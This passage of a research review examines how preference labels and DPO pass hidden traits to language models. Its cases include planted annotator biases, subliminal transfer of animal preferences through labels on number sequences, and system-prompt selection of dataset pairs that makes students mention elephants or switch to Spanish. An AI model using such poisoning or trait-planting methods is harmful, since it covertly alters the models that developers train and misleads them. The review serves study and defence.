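Gaebler and colleagues also planted a bias of known strength. They took pairs of answers that recommended different jobs to a named person, and changed a growing share of the preferences to favour the gender stereotype. They fine-tuned ordinary neural reward models on the altered pairs, then used them to select answers for supervised fine-tuning. As the share of altered preferences grew, the trained models made more stereotyped job recommendations, and the bias spread to film recommendations.

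Rubric-based reward models passed on little of this bias. Their rubric scores whether a person's gender changed the recommendation, but not whether the change followed the stereotype, so the weights cannot directly encode a preference for stereotypes. The comparison somewhat favours the rubric, because the group fitted it to half as many altered pairs, together with unaltered rankings from the other topics.

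DPO has no rubric to limit what it can learn from the labels. In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) added a signature to the end of each answer in the UltraFeedback dataset, using first names that suggested a gender and a race. They simulated 60 annotators who, on average, favoured women's names and names associated with black Americans by about 1 in log-odds. An annotator with this bias picks the favoured signature 73% of the time when two answers are otherwise equal.

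During DPO, the probability that Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct gave to women's names rose from 50% to 96%, and to names associated with black Americans from 52% to 99%. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model ended at almost the same levels.

The student's bias can exceed the annotators' because DPO treats their preference as a difference in reward. At the exact solution, a reward difference of 1 multiplies the odds of the favoured name by e^(1/β), which is 7.4 at β = 0.5 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. In the small Qwen model, the odds of a woman's name rose about 27-fold.

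With real annotators, similar label biases towards length and Markdown formatting had different effects. In MultiPref, a dataset with 227 annotators, answers much longer than their partner and answers with Markdown (such as headings and bullet points) each won with log-odds of about 1. DPO made the small model's answers 96 tokens longer on average and the Llama model's 68 tokens longer. The share of the small model's answers with Markdown, adjusted for length, rose only from 58% to 62%, which was within the variation between runs. In the Llama model, the share hardly changed.

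DPO still taught both student models to rank answers with Markdown higher, though they did not write noticeably more of them. The reward implied by a trained student was nearly 7 percentage points better at predicting held-out labels on pairs that differed in Markdown than on other pairs. A developer who looked only at the students' answers would have missed this.

Ferrara and colleagues propose a correction that adds a bias term to the DPO loss:

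loss = −log σ(βρ + bd)

Here b is the annotators' estimated bias towards a feature, and d is 1 if only the chosen answer has the feature, −1 if only the rejected one has it, and 0 otherwise. If annotators favour long answers, the correction gives a win for a long answer less influence on the student and a win for a short one more. It removed 81 to 95% of the shift in names and about half of the increase in length.

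A developer has to name the feature in advance, and fixing one bias can worsen another. For example, an existing method that penalises length, used at its published strength, cut the small model's answers to 138 tokens but raised its Markdown rate to 70%.

The labels also can't determine how large b should be. If we subtract some amount from every annotator's bias and add it to the reward of every answer with the feature, the predicted probability of every label stays the same. When the feature is length, the labels therefore can't distinguish between annotators sharing a bias towards long answers and long answers being better. By default, the method keeps the feature about as common as it was in the reference model, and a developer who wants a different rate has to choose it.

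### Correcting many AI labels with a few human ones

A small set of more reliable labels can provide some of the missing information. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, have both people and the AI judge label a small set of pairs, and use the disagreements to correct the loss on a much larger set that only the AI has labelled:

corrected loss = average loss on AI labels − average of (loss with AI label − loss with human label)

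The second average covers only the human-labelled pairs. If the two sets of pairs came from different models, each human-labelled pair also gets a weight to correct for the difference.

The bracket is zero where the human and the AI agree. Where they disagree, let u be βρ with the human's preferred answer as the chosen one. The bracket is then log σ(u) − log σ(−u), which equals u. Because the bracket is subtracted, the loss falls as the student moves towards the human's choice. The push towards that choice doesn't weaken as u grows, unlike the push from an ordinary DPO pair.

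In the main tests, the group imitated an AI judge by randomly flipping 40% of the labels in human preference data, then restored the human labels on a random 20% of the pairs. Ordinary DPO used this mixture unchanged, with about a third of the labels still wrong. In another test, Qwen3-1.7B served as the AI judge and the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B replaced the human labellers. The figures are win rates in per cent. Answers were sampled at a temperature of 0.1, which makes them nearly deterministic.

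| Test | Before DPO | DPO, mixed labels | DPO, corrected loss | DPO, all reliable labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation, random flips | 47.84 | 65.00 | 78.82 | 80.37 |
| Dialogue, random flips | 44.00 | 55.30 | 67.05 | 68.02 |
| Dialogue, Qwen3-1.7B as judge | 48.27 | 72.26 | 79.08 | 83.70 |

With random flips, which don't favour any trait, the correction closed about 90% of the gap between mixed and fully reliable labels. The test with a real judge is closer to the problem of unintended traits, because a model's errors can all favour the same trait. In that test, the correction closed 60% of the gap. The larger Qwen model both supplied the reliable labels and decided the win rates, so the result measures agreement with that model rather than with people.

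While preparing a summarisation test of a related method, Xia and colleagues were surprised to find that Qwen3-1.7B could give high-quality labels. They then used the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B as the unreliable judge and gpt-oss-20b as the reliable one. This is only weak evidence that the smaller Qwen model was the better judge, because they did not compare the two directly.

### Raters from four countries

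Preference labels might also pass on traits of the raters that are unrelated to the conversations they rated. Researchers at Stanford tested this in a small, exploratory experiment with PRISM, a dataset of conversations in which people from many countries scored language models' answers. They took about 600 pairs from raters in each of four countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile and Mexico), using only conversations that were not meant to be about values or controversial subjects. They then trained a separate copy of Qwen2.5-0.5B on each country's pairs, using DPO with β = 0.1.

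The test for opinion transfer compared each student's answers to GlobalOpinionsQA, a set of 2,556 questions from international surveys, with those of people in the four countries. If raters had passed on their country's opinions, each student should have matched its own country unusually well. Instead, all four students matched American and British opinion best. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the advantage for a student's own country was +0.022 for the United States, +0.021 for the United Kingdom, −0.016 for Mexico and −0.033 for Chile, and all four confidence intervals included zero.

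The American and British students differed slightly in style, with reliable differences in three of 22 measured features. The American student used more colons and a more varied vocabulary, and the British student used more question marks. Chance alone would produce about one such difference among 22 features. A classifier using all 22 correctly identified which student had written an answer 52.67% ± 9.57% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

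The experiment is evidence against a large transfer of opinions from a few hundred neutral pairs to a model of this size. It can't rule out a small effect, or a larger one with more data. The experiments with animal-loving judges used up to 30,000 pairs for DPO. The model's size probably doesn't fully explain the result, since a Qwen model of the same size readily learned the bias towards certain names. But in that experiment the labels favoured the feature that the researchers later measured, whereas here a preference about everyday answers would have had to change opinions on unrelated subjects.

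The classifier also examined only the students' answers, so its results cannot show whether the raters' labels contained no trace of nationality or contained one that the students did not pick up. Even a clear difference between the students would have been hard to interpret, because raters in each country held their own conversations, so the prompts and answers differed as well as the labels. Training a second student for each country on swapped labels would help separate the effect of the raters' choices from that of the conversations.

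## A judge that scored number sequences by log-probability

In the number-sequence experiment by Magistrali and colleagues, a student with no animal instruction wrote every sequence. This kept the judge's choices separate from the writing of the text, unlike in the PRISM experiment.

### How the judge selected the pairs

The student and the judge were both copies of Qwen2.5-7B. Most model judges give a verdict in words, and the effect was much weaker when the group tried that. In the main experiment, the judge instead computed the log-probability of each of the student's five continuations twice. The first time, its system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) told it to love the target animal, and the second time its system prompt was neutral. The score was the difference:

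score = log p(sequence, given the animal prompt) − log p(sequence, given the neutral prompt)

The continuation with the highest score became the chosen answer and the one with the lowest became the rejected answer. Here is an invented example with a cat-loving judge:

| Continuation | Log-probability, neutral prompt | Log-probability, cat prompt | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 412, 87, 663 | −21.0 | −20.4 | +0.6 | unused |
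| 120, 240, 360 | −18.2 | −18.5 | −0.3 | unused |
| 905, 31, 578 | −24.6 | −23.2 | +1.4 | chosen |
| 300, 299, 298 | −19.9 | −21.0 | −1.1 | rejected |
| 76, 814, 259 | −22.3 | −22.1 | +0.2 | unused |

The cat prompt makes "905, 31, 578" about four times as likely (e^1.4) and "300, 299, 298" about a third as likely (e^−1.1). The sequence "120, 240, 360" is the most probable under both prompts, but the judge doesn't pick it because the cat prompt makes it slightly less likely. The difference in log-probability between the two prompts is a log-likelihood ratio, which statisticians use to decide which of two sources produced a text. The judge is in effect picking the sequence that most strongly suggests the cat prompt was its source.

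Without the subtraction, the choice would mostly reflect which sequences the model assigns high probability in general. In Kim and Choi's reinforcement-learning experiments, 96 to 99.6% of the judges' effect on the student came from the part of the scores that judges with different animals shared. Subtracting a neutral score removes that part, so this judge probably gave a much cleaner signal than an ordinary judge would.

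The score also fits neatly into the exact solution from which DPO is derived, where the reward multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β). Suppose the reward is the judge's score, β is 1, and the student trains under the same neutral prompt that the judge uses. The reference probability then cancels:

p(sequence) = q(sequence) · p(sequence, given the cat prompt) / q(sequence) = p(sequence, given the cat prompt)

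The ideal student would write numbers exactly as the cat-loving judge would, even though the judge wrote none of the sequences it trained on. Swapping the labels reverses the sign of the reward, so the ideal student shifts equally far in the opposite direction and produces the sequences the judge favours less often than before training. A smaller β makes both shifts larger. Real runs only approximate this, partly because always labelling the higher-scoring sequence as the winner makes the judge look more certain than the Bradley–Terry model assumes.

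This calculation concerns only numbers. The student's answers about animals can also change, as they did in the experiments of Cloud and colleagues, because the same parameters produce both the numbers and the answers.

### Swapping the labels reversed the trait

After training the students with DPO on up to 30,000 pairs, the group asked them multiple-choice questions about their favourite animal and used two measures to compare how strongly they favoured the judge's target. The preference shift is the average change in a student's preference for the target, relative to the control student. The win rate is the percentage of questions on which one student gave the target a higher probability than another student did. The published standard errors match those for 50 questions.

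The shifts are in points. A shift of +5 may not mean five more "cat" answers in every hundred, because a chart of the differences between normal and swapped students uses logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. We can still compare the shifts with one another. The last two columns show the shared and label-dependent shifts, calculated with their formulas.

| Judge's animal | Normal labels | Swapped labels | Shared shift | Label-dependent shift |
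|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | +5.47 | −7.87 | −1.20 | +6.67 |
| Lion | +9.51 | −3.73 | +2.89 | +6.62 |
| Panda | +0.29 | −1.07 | −0.39 | +0.68 |

For cats and lions, training on the same pairs installed the trait when the labels were normal and suppressed it when they were swapped. The student with normal cat labels gave "cat" a higher probability than the control did on 80% of the questions, compared with 2% for the student with swapped labels. For lions, the figures were 96% and 4%. The two datasets for each animal contained identical prompts and sequences, so nobody could have determined from the text alone which one would install the trait and which would suppress it.

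The normal run alone would also have given a misleading comparison between the two animals. The lion shift was nearly twice the cat shift, but most of that difference came from the shared part, and the label-dependent parts were almost equal.

The gap between the normal and swapped students was always largest for the judge's own animal, including in the panda experiment, so training didn't simply raise or lower the students' preference for animals in general.

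### Supervised fine-tuning on the same pairs

Magistrali and colleagues also used the pairs for supervised fine-tuning. Here the normal student imitated the chosen sequences and the swapped student imitated the rejected ones. A third method applied fine-tuning and then DPO. The next table gives the total gap between the normal and swapped students, which is twice the label-dependent shift. The percentage in brackets is the normal student's win rate against the swapped one, so 50% would mean no consistent difference.

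| Training | Cat | Lion | Panda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.22 (70%) | 2.26 (96%) | 1.35 (84%) |
| Fine-tuning, two rounds | 1.92 (68%) | 3.72 (96%) | 1.92 (84%) |
| DPO | 13.34 (82%) | 13.24 (96%) | 1.36 (52%) |
| DPO, two rounds | 8.24 (88%) | 9.58 (92%) | 0.18 (42%) |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 6.57 (80%) | 12.13 (98%) | 4.48 (70%) |

One round of DPO produced a gap eleven times as large as fine-tuning did for cats and six times as large for lions. Some of this difference comes from how the methods use a pair. If the judge's scores are roughly normally distributed, the best of five sequences scores on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean and the worst 1.16 below. Fine-tuning uses only one of the two, while DPO trains on the contrast between them, which is 2.33 standard deviations. Fine-tuning also reinforces every feature of a sequence, including those that didn't affect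 the score, whereas features common to both sequences largely cancel in DPO.

The wider contrast explains a factor of about two. The rest must depend on things like the learning rates, β and the length of training, so these ratios are specific to this set-up.

The small shifts from fine-tuning were still fairly consistent. The lion gap was only 2.26, but the normal student preferred lions more strongly than the swapped student did on 96% of the questions. A test that counts only the students' top answers could easily miss this kind of change.

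As a benchmark, the group fine-tuned students on numbers that the animal-loving model had written itself, as in the original subliminal learning experiments. This raised the preference for cats by 6.52, for lions by 1.40 and for pandas by 4.64, relative to the control. DPO on the judge's choices came close to the benchmark for cats and moved the student almost seven times as far for lions. A developer therefore can't assume that the effect will be small just because each label contains so little information. The methods differ, however, so the comparison doesn't show that labels carry a trait better than text does.

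### A second round of training

Developers often repeat preference training, using the newly trained model to write the next set of answers. Magistrali and colleagues write in their abstract that the transmitted traits "even strengthen across iterative alignment rounds". Their results support this for fine-tuning but not for DPO, as they acknowledge on their project page.

For the second round, the normal and swapped students each wrote new continuations of the same prompts, and the judge scored them again. With fine-tuning, the gap between the students grew by more than 40% for every animal. The win rates hardly moved, so the preference grew without becoming more consistent across questions. For cats, all of the growth came from the swapped student, whose shift went from −0.32 after the first round to −1.03 after the second. The normal student's shift barely changed, from +0.90 to +0.89.

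With DPO, the gap shrank by 38% for cats and 28% for lions, and almost disappeared for pandas. The separate shifts show that these declines had different causes:

| Judge's animal | Normal, round 1 | Normal, round 2 | Swapped, round 1 | Swapped, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | +5.47 | +5.94 | −7.87 | −2.30 |
| Lion | +9.51 | +5.46 | −3.73 | −4.12 |
| Panda | +0.29 | −0.19 | −1.07 | −0.37 |

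The preference for cats rose slightly in the second round for the student with normal cat labels, and the gap between the two students narrowed because the swapped student recovered most of its lost preference. A developer who ran two rounds of DPO with a judge that prefers cats would therefore have no reason to expect the trait to fade, even though the total effect fell. For lions, by contrast, the normal student lost much of the preference it had gained.

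The second round is also a weaker test of the labels, because each student trained on its own sequences, whereas both had trained on the same ones in the first round. The gap between the students therefore reflects differences in the text as well as in the labels.

The cause of DPO's decline is unclear. A student trained with DPO may write less varied sequences, which would leave the judge less to choose between. Alternatively, the decline may occur because the student matches the judge less closely after one round of DPO, and transfer through numbers works best between models with the same starting parameters. Comparing the spread of the judge's scores in the two rounds would test the first explanation, and using an updated copy of the student as the judge would test the second.

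### Why the panda preference barely moved

DPO with a panda-loving judge had almost no effect. The normal student beat the swapped one on 52% of questions, with a standard error of 7 points. Magistrali and colleagues conjecture that the judge's baseline preference explains this. Telling a model that already likes pandas to love them may barely change the probabilities it assigns to numbers. The scores would then all be close to zero, and small accidental differences would decide which sequences won.

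*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* notes that Qwen2.5-7B strongly prefers pandas under its default system prompt. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) measured a 16.6% probability that the model's answer to a question about its favourite animal opens with "panda", compared with 1.7% for "cat".

But the preference can still pass through numbers when the baseline is strong. When Yanagisawa and colleagues fine-tuned the model on sequences from a panda-loving copy, the probability of "panda" rose to 59.1%, compared with 17.0% after training on sequences from a neutral copy. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, also found that the panda preference transferred, slightly more strongly than in the original experiment.

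These results come from supervised fine-tuning on a teacher's text, but they are also relevant to the judge. The panda-loving teacher writes the sequences that the panda prompt makes more likely, and the judge's score measures that increase in probability. If the prompt barely changed the probabilities, the teacher's text should have carried little of the trait.

The results from the judge's own pairs also count against the conjecture. With fine-tuning, the panda gap was slightly larger than the cat gap, and the normal student won on 84% of the questions. With fine-tuning followed by DPO, the gap was more than three times as large as with DPO alone. All of these runs started from the same panda pairs, so the pairs must have contained a usable signal. A weak signal from the judge would not by itself explain the failure, which seems to come from how DPO acted on this student.

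The easiest test of the conjecture, which requires no training, is to measure the spread of the judge's five scores for each prompt under the panda, cat and lion instructions. If the conjecture is right, the panda scores should be closer together than the cat or lion scores. The group could also reword the panda instruction and check how often the judge still picks the same pair, since choices that depend on accidental differences should change more often.

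A stronger test would change the baseline. Qwen's favourite animal depends on its system prompt, so the group could repeat the experiment under a neutral prompt that makes pandas less popular. If the baseline is the cause, the panda effect should grow. They would need to run cats and lions under the same prompt, because changing it can affect transfer for other reasons. In fine-tuning experiments with a wolf-loving teacher, *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* reports that "wolf" appeared in 20.8% of the student's answers when both training and testing used Qwen's default prompt, and in 97.9% with a prompt that called the model ChatGPT.

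The test should also include many more animals, because one weak result out of three fits almost any explanation. In the experiments of Yanagisawa and colleagues, dragons had nearly the same baseline as pandas and also transferred strongly. Dogs fell from a baseline of 10.2% to 1.8% after training on numbers from a dog-loving teacher. So a high baseline can be followed by either a rise or a fall, at least in fine-tuning.

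The training settings need the same care because they affect how strongly traits transfer. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes students trained with DPO on pairs that a biased system prompt had helped select from an existing dataset. Transfer increased with β and did not occur when β was small. Low-rank adapters, which restrict each update to a few directions, also transferred traits more strongly than full fine-tuning. In a supervised experiment with 25,800 sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a fully fine-tuned student named cats as its favourite 3% of the time, compared with 87% for a student with the smallest possible adapter.

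Feng and colleagues suggest that such restrictions favour simple solutions, and that adopting the teacher's preference may be a simpler way to fit the numbers than learning their patterns one by one. But restricting the student doesn't always lead it to adopt the preference. In Qwen2.5-7B, Yanagisawa and colleagues added a KL penalty that was strongest early in supervised fine-tuning, which cut the average rise in the target animal's probability from 9.1 percentage points to 0.1.

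Magistrali and colleagues report neither β nor the adapter rank, so it's hard to tell whether their settings happened to suit cats and lions better than pandas. A fair comparison would use the same range of settings for every animal.

### How far the controls go

Unlike the label-dependent shifts, the shared shifts depend on a baseline, and the control students had themselves learned to prefer likely sequences. In the invented example, the uninstructed judge would choose "120, 240, 360" and reject "905, 31, 578", which the cat-loving judge chose.

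If this training moves the control student's preference for cats by c points from its starting value, the normal, swapped and shared shifts all include −c. The shared shifts of −1.20 for cats and +2.89 for lions may therefore reflect changes in the control student as much as changes in the other two. A better control would assign random labels to the same pairs, and the untrained model would provide a second baseline.

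A matched control matters most for an animal to which the model already assigns a high probability. Yanagisawa and colleagues tracked 12 animals in five models during fine-tuning on numbers from an uninstructed teacher. The higher an animal's starting probability, the more that probability fluctuated (correlation 0.87). We should therefore expect some movement in the preference for pandas even from data with no panda signal.

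The standard errors reflect only variation between the 50 questions, and don't show how much the results might change if the group generated new sequences and trained again. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* found that most of the variation in its fine-tuning results came from the random seed for generating the data, and little from the seed for training. Repeating the experiment with several sets of sequences would therefore be more informative than asking the same students more questions.

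The multiple-choice test covers only part of a student's behaviour. Feng and colleagues recommend also counting how often a student mentions the animal when answering everyday requests, such as one for a short story, because direct questions can miss most of the transfer. Multiple choice does avoid the problem that students may not answer open questions in the requested form. Van der Weijden and colleagues found that after fine-tuning on numbers from animal-loving teachers, only about half of Qwen's answers named a single animal as requested.

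The group chose cats, lions and pandas after a preliminary analysis. That selection can't explain why swapping the labels reversed the effect for cats and lions, but it makes the three animals a poor basis for estimating how often a judge's preference would transfer. In the fine-tuning experiments of van der Weijden and colleagues, Qwen chose elephants, dogs and tigers less often after training on numbers from a teacher that favoured them.

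## The same judge answering in words, and a trait that moved the wrong way

Developers usually show a judge two answers and ask which is better, rather than having it score them by log-probability. Magistrali and colleagues tried this in an appendix with the same three animals and the same student model, and they describe the results as preliminary. When the judge was the original model, the labels had the opposite effect. For every animal, on most questions, the student with normal labels favoured the target less than the student with swapped labels did.

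### How the judge chose

The student wrote two continuations of each number sequence instead of five. The judge received them as "Response M" and "Response I", with instructions to choose the one that better reflected its "inner preferences" and not to favour an answer because of its position. Most judging prompts are about quality, so this one gave the trait an unusually good chance to affect the choice.

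The group read the probabilities of "M" and "I" as the first word of the judge's reply, rather than using a written verdict. They then swapped the two sequences and read the probabilities again. The sequence with the higher average probability became the chosen answer for DPO.

Averaging removes any fixed preference for a position or a letter. If the judge gives "M" a probability of 90% regardless of the sequences, each sequence gets 90% once and 10% once, so both average 50%. But the method almost always produces a winner, and an average of 50.1% counts as much as one of 90%.

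The group compared three judges. The first was the original Qwen2.5-7B with a system prompt telling it to love the target animal. Its results were weak, so they also used the benchmark student from the main experiment, which had acquired its preference through fine-tuning on numbers from an animal-loving model. They tested this student as a judge with and without the animal prompt.

### Both sets of labels raised the preference for cats

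The figures below are win rates over 50 test questions, as in the main experiment. If the trait had transferred as intended, the normal student would have beaten the swapped one on well over 50% of questions, and the swapped student would have beaten the control on fewer than 50%.

| Judge | Comparison | Cat | Lion | Panda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with animal prompt | Normal beats swapped | 0% | 12% | 34% |
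| | Normal beats control | 82% | 72% | 54% |
| | Swapped beats control | 100% | 100% | 66% |
| Fine-tuned, with animal prompt | Normal beats swapped | 2% | 84% | 62% |
| | Normal beats control | 88% | 98% | 52% |
| | Swapped beats control | 100% | 74% | 36% |
| Fine-tuned, no animal prompt | Normal beats swapped | 0% | 58% | 70% |
| | Normal beats control | 78% | 98% | 82% |
| | Swapped beats control | 98% | 96% | 66% |

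With the original judge, the normal student gave "cat" a higher probability than the control did on 41 of the 50 questions, and the swapped student gave it a higher probability than the normal student did on all 50. Both sets of labels raised the preference for cats, but the normal labels, which were meant to raise it, did so less than the swapped labels.

A developer who trained only the normal student would have seen cats become more popular and concluded that the cat-loving judge had passed on its trait. But swapping the judge's labels would have made cats even more popular.

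A win rate of 0% for the normal student is a consistent separation in the wrong direction. If the labels had made no difference, the normal student would have won on about half of the questions. Magistrali and colleagues interpret the original judge's results as "robustness" to the transfer of hidden preferences because the labels did not produce a significant separation in the expected direction, but elsewhere in the appendix they acknowledge that the swapped students often showed the stronger preference.

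The reversal may still have been small. A win rate measures how often one student comes out ahead, not by how much, and the group doesn't report the size of the shifts for these judges. In the main experiment, for example, fine-tuning had a 96% win rate for lions even though the gap was less than a fifth as large as DPO's.

The fine-tuned judge produced the expected order for lions and pandas, which the group attributes to its stronger built-in bias. But the strength of that bias doesn't predict the results for individual animals. As students in the main experiment, the cat-loving judge beat the control on 96% of questions and the lion-loving judge beat it on only 60%. The cat-loving judge's labels had the opposite of the intended effect, while the lion-loving judge's labels gave the best result in the table when that judge also had the animal prompt.

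### What the error bars leave out

The published errors match the formula for a proportion p measured on n independent questions:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

For a win rate of 70% and 50 questions, this gives √(0.7 × 0.3 / 50) = 0.0648, the 6.48 percentage points in the paper. At 0% the formula gives zero, so the paper reports the cat result as 0% ± 0%, but a standard 95% interval for 0 out of 50 runs from 0 to about 7%, even if the questions are independent. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against such error bars for small tests and recommends Bayesian intervals or more suitable classical ones.

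The 50 questions aren't independent either, because they are all versions of a single multiple-choice question about the model's favourite animal. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains that a group of perfectly correlated questions counts as only one observation. Even a correlation of 0.2 between the results on any two questions would raise the standard error on a 70% win rate from 6.5 points to about 21.

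The larger problem is that a new pair of students might behave differently, and asking more questions would not fix this. The appendix reports one normal and one swapped student for each judge and animal. Counting each pair as one result gives nine results, five in the wrong direction and four in the right one, which is about what chance would produce.

Cats reversed with all three judges, but this could still be chance. If every direction were random, at least one of the three animals would reverse with all three judges in about a third of such experiments. The two fine-tuned judges were also the same model with different prompts, so their results are not fully independent. The 0% win rate is therefore strong evidence about two particular students, but only weak evidence about judges that answer in words.

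### Why both students moved the same way

Seventeen of the 18 students in the table gave the target animal a higher probability than the control did on most questions. This suggests a large shift that doesn't depend on the direction of the labels. DPO could cause such a shift through the likelihood displacement that Cho and colleagues describe. Students with different judges also usually moved in the same direction in Kim and Choi's reinforcement-learning experiments.

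Which animals gain may depend on the student's prior. Qwen2.5-7B strongly prefers pandas by default, and the test divides its probability among five animals, so training that weakens the preference for pandas leaves more probability for the other four. This fits the original judge's results, in which cats and lions gained on many more questions than pandas did.

The apparent shift could also come from the control. The appendix describes no control student trained with a neutral judge that answers in words. It repeats the fine-tuned model's win rates against the control from the main experiment, so the researchers probably reused that control, which had learned to favour likely number sequences. If that training weakened its preference for cats and lions, almost any other student would seem to favour them more.

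None of this explains why the swapped students gained more than the normal ones. A shared shift is the same for both groups, and changing the control doesn't affect a direct comparison between them.

### What could have reversed the order

Position preferences are common among judges. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had four families of open models compare pairs of ordinary answers in both orders. Qwen 2.5 picked a different winner in 42.1% of pairs when the order changed, and Gemma 2 in 78.8%. A judge choosing at random would do so in 50%. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found similar rates of 44.4% for a small Qwen3 model and 76.2% for Llama3-8B-Instruct. A judge probably has even less basis for choosing between two lists of random numbers than between two ordinary answers.

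The choice of letters may have added to the problem. "I" can also begin a sentence such as "I prefer Response M", so some of the probability on "I" may have had nothing to do with Response I.

Averaging over both orders cancels these habits when they are constant, but it also leaves very little of the judge's real preference. Suppose a judge would pick one sequence 60% of the time if it had no position preference. If it instead picks the first position 98% of the time when the sequences are equally good, its average probability of picking the favoured sequence drops to 50.8%. That sequence still wins, but a slight change in how the judge reads the two orders could reverse the label.

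Awuni and colleagues counted a pair as a tie when the winner changed with the order of the two responses, whereas Magistrali and colleagues used such pairs as ordinary training labels. Position preferences could therefore have weakened the trait signal considerably. But they don't explain a reversal, because a weak signal should leave the students close together or in a random order.

A more promising explanation is that the judge's choices mostly reflected a general preference for some number sequences over others. The main experiment subtracted a neutral score to remove that preference, but this one did not. Awuni and colleagues found that judges tend to favour text they can easily predict. If this judge did the same, its normal labels mainly rewarded predictable sequences and its swapped labels mainly rewarded unpredictable ones, and both carried very little signal about the animal.

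If learning to favour predictable sequences made Qwen less fond of cats, the control's fondness would fall the most, because its training pairs contrasted the most and least likely of five sequences. The normal student's would fall less, because its judge followed predictability only loosely, and the swapped student would become fonder of cats. The three students ranked in this order on most of the cat questions.

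The main experiment gives this idea only mixed support. If the control had become less fond of both cats and lions, the shared shifts measured against it would tend to be positive for both. They were +2.89 for lions but −1.20 for cats.

The labels could also have carried a real trait signal that favoured a different animal. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) studied supervised fine-tuning with 30 favourite colours, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct among other models. A teacher's data sometimes increased the student's preference for another colour more than for the teacher's favourite. If the cat-loving judge's labels increased the student's preference for lions more than for cats, the share for cats could fall even though the judge's trait had influenced the student.

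Van der Weijden and colleagues found reversals without a judge, for elephants, dogs and tigers. They repeated the fine-tuning with five random seeds, but all five runs for an animal used the same 10,000 examples, so chance features of that dataset could have affected every run. A general resistance in the student probably doesn't fully explain the result for cats, because its preference for them rose readily in the main experiment.

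### Runs that would separate the explanations

Without any new training, the group could report how much each student's preference for each of the five animals shifted. If cats also became more popular among students whose judge loved lions, the rise in the cat experiment probably had little to do with the judge's trait. If another animal gained more than cats from the cat-loving judge's normal labels, transfer between traits would become more plausible.

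Testing the untrained model on the same questions would show whether the control's answers had changed. The test should also shuffle the answer options. In the published example, cat is option B and lion is option E, so a student that only became more likely to choose a particular letter could appear to have developed a stronger preference for an animal. Kim and Choi found that the direction of an effect on forced-choice questions often reversed when they changed the order of the options.

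The group could measure how much the animal prompt influenced the labels by giving the same pairs to the original judge with a neutral prompt. If 95% of the labels stayed the same, the trait could have affected only the remaining 5%. Training normal and swapped students on the neutral judge's labels would test whether the judge's general preferences explain the reversal. If the swapped student again showed a stronger preference for cats, the cat prompt was not needed for the reversal.

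The group could also subtract the neutral judge's average probability for each sequence from the cat-loving judge's, and choose the sequence with the larger difference. This would keep the question in words but remove the model's general preferences, as the main experiment did. If the preference for cats then moved in the expected direction, the missing subtraction would be a better explanation for the failure than the use of words. If it didn't, the group could test whether the number of candidates matters. With normally distributed scores, the average gap between the best and worst of five sequences is 2.33 standard deviations, compared with 1.13 for two sequences.

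A control with random labels would help here too, provided the group averaged over several random assignments.

These comparisons all need repeated runs, preferably with new number sequences each time. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* used six data-generation seeds for most of its fine-tuning experiments. Six pairs of students would be just enough for a simple test of direction, since the chance of all six shifting the same way by luck is about 3%. If the results were mixed, the group would need to run more pairs and measure the size of each shift.

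## Pairs selected from an existing dataset by a system prompt

A student model can also acquire a trait from existing preference data without any new answers or changed labels. Aden-Ali and colleagues used a model with a system prompt only to choose which pairs to keep from Tulu 2.5, a public preference dataset for training general assistants. They call this method logit-linear selection. After DPO on the selected pairs, some students mentioned elephants in advice about budgeting, and others answered English questions in Spanish.

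### Scoring each pair

The method needs a teacher model and a system prompt that describes the trait, such as an instruction to love owls. The teacher writes nothing. The group computes its margin between the chosen and rejected answers twice, with the system prompt s and without it, and the score is the difference:

score = [log p(chosen, given s) − log p(rejected, given s)] − [log p(chosen) − log p(rejected)]

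Log-probabilities add up over tokens, so long answers tend to produce large differences. The group therefore divides each score by the total number of tokens in the two answers. They then drop every pair with a score of zero or less and keep only the highest-scoring few per cent of the rest. In this invented example, the cut-off keeps the top third of the positive scores:

| Pair | Margin, no system prompt | Margin, owl prompt | Change | Tokens in both answers | Score | Result |
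|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +4.0 | +4.6 | +0.6 | 60 | +0.010 | below the cut-off |
| B | −2.5 | −1.6 | +0.9 | 30 | +0.030 | kept |
| C | +1.0 | +2.2 | +1.2 | 60 | +0.020 | below the cut-off |
| D | +6.0 | +5.2 | −0.8 | 40 | −0.020 | negative |
| E | −1.0 | −1.3 | −0.3 | 60 | −0.005 | negative |

Pair C has the largest change, but it is spread over twice as many tokens as in pair B. The teacher favours the rejected response in pair B with or without the system prompt, but the pair is still selected because the owl prompt weakens that preference.

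The judge that scored number sequences by log-probability used a similar difference, but it also labelled which sequence was better. This method keeps the dataset's labels, so it can only handle a label that goes against the trait by discarding the pair.

If the teacher is also the student's starting model, the score before dividing by length is the ρ that the student would have if it answered exactly as the system prompt demands. So on the selected pairs, following the system prompt would lower the DPO loss by an especially large amount.

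Ordinary filtering can have a similar effect. Developers often keep only the pairs on which a judge has a clear preference, as LLM-jp did, and a judge with a trait will tend to keep pairs that favour that trait. But the judge's preference mostly depends on other qualities, so this filtering would probably select for the trait much more weakly.

### Animals, languages and an evil ruler

Aden-Ali and colleagues first tested ten animals, using a system prompt that told the teacher to love the animal and mention it in everything it wrote. They removed every pair that mentioned the animal, cut the answers to 32 tokens and kept only pairs with the top 5% of positive scores, which left about 70,000 pairs. They then trained students for one pass over these pairs, with β = 0.04, and asked them ten everyday questions 100 times each.

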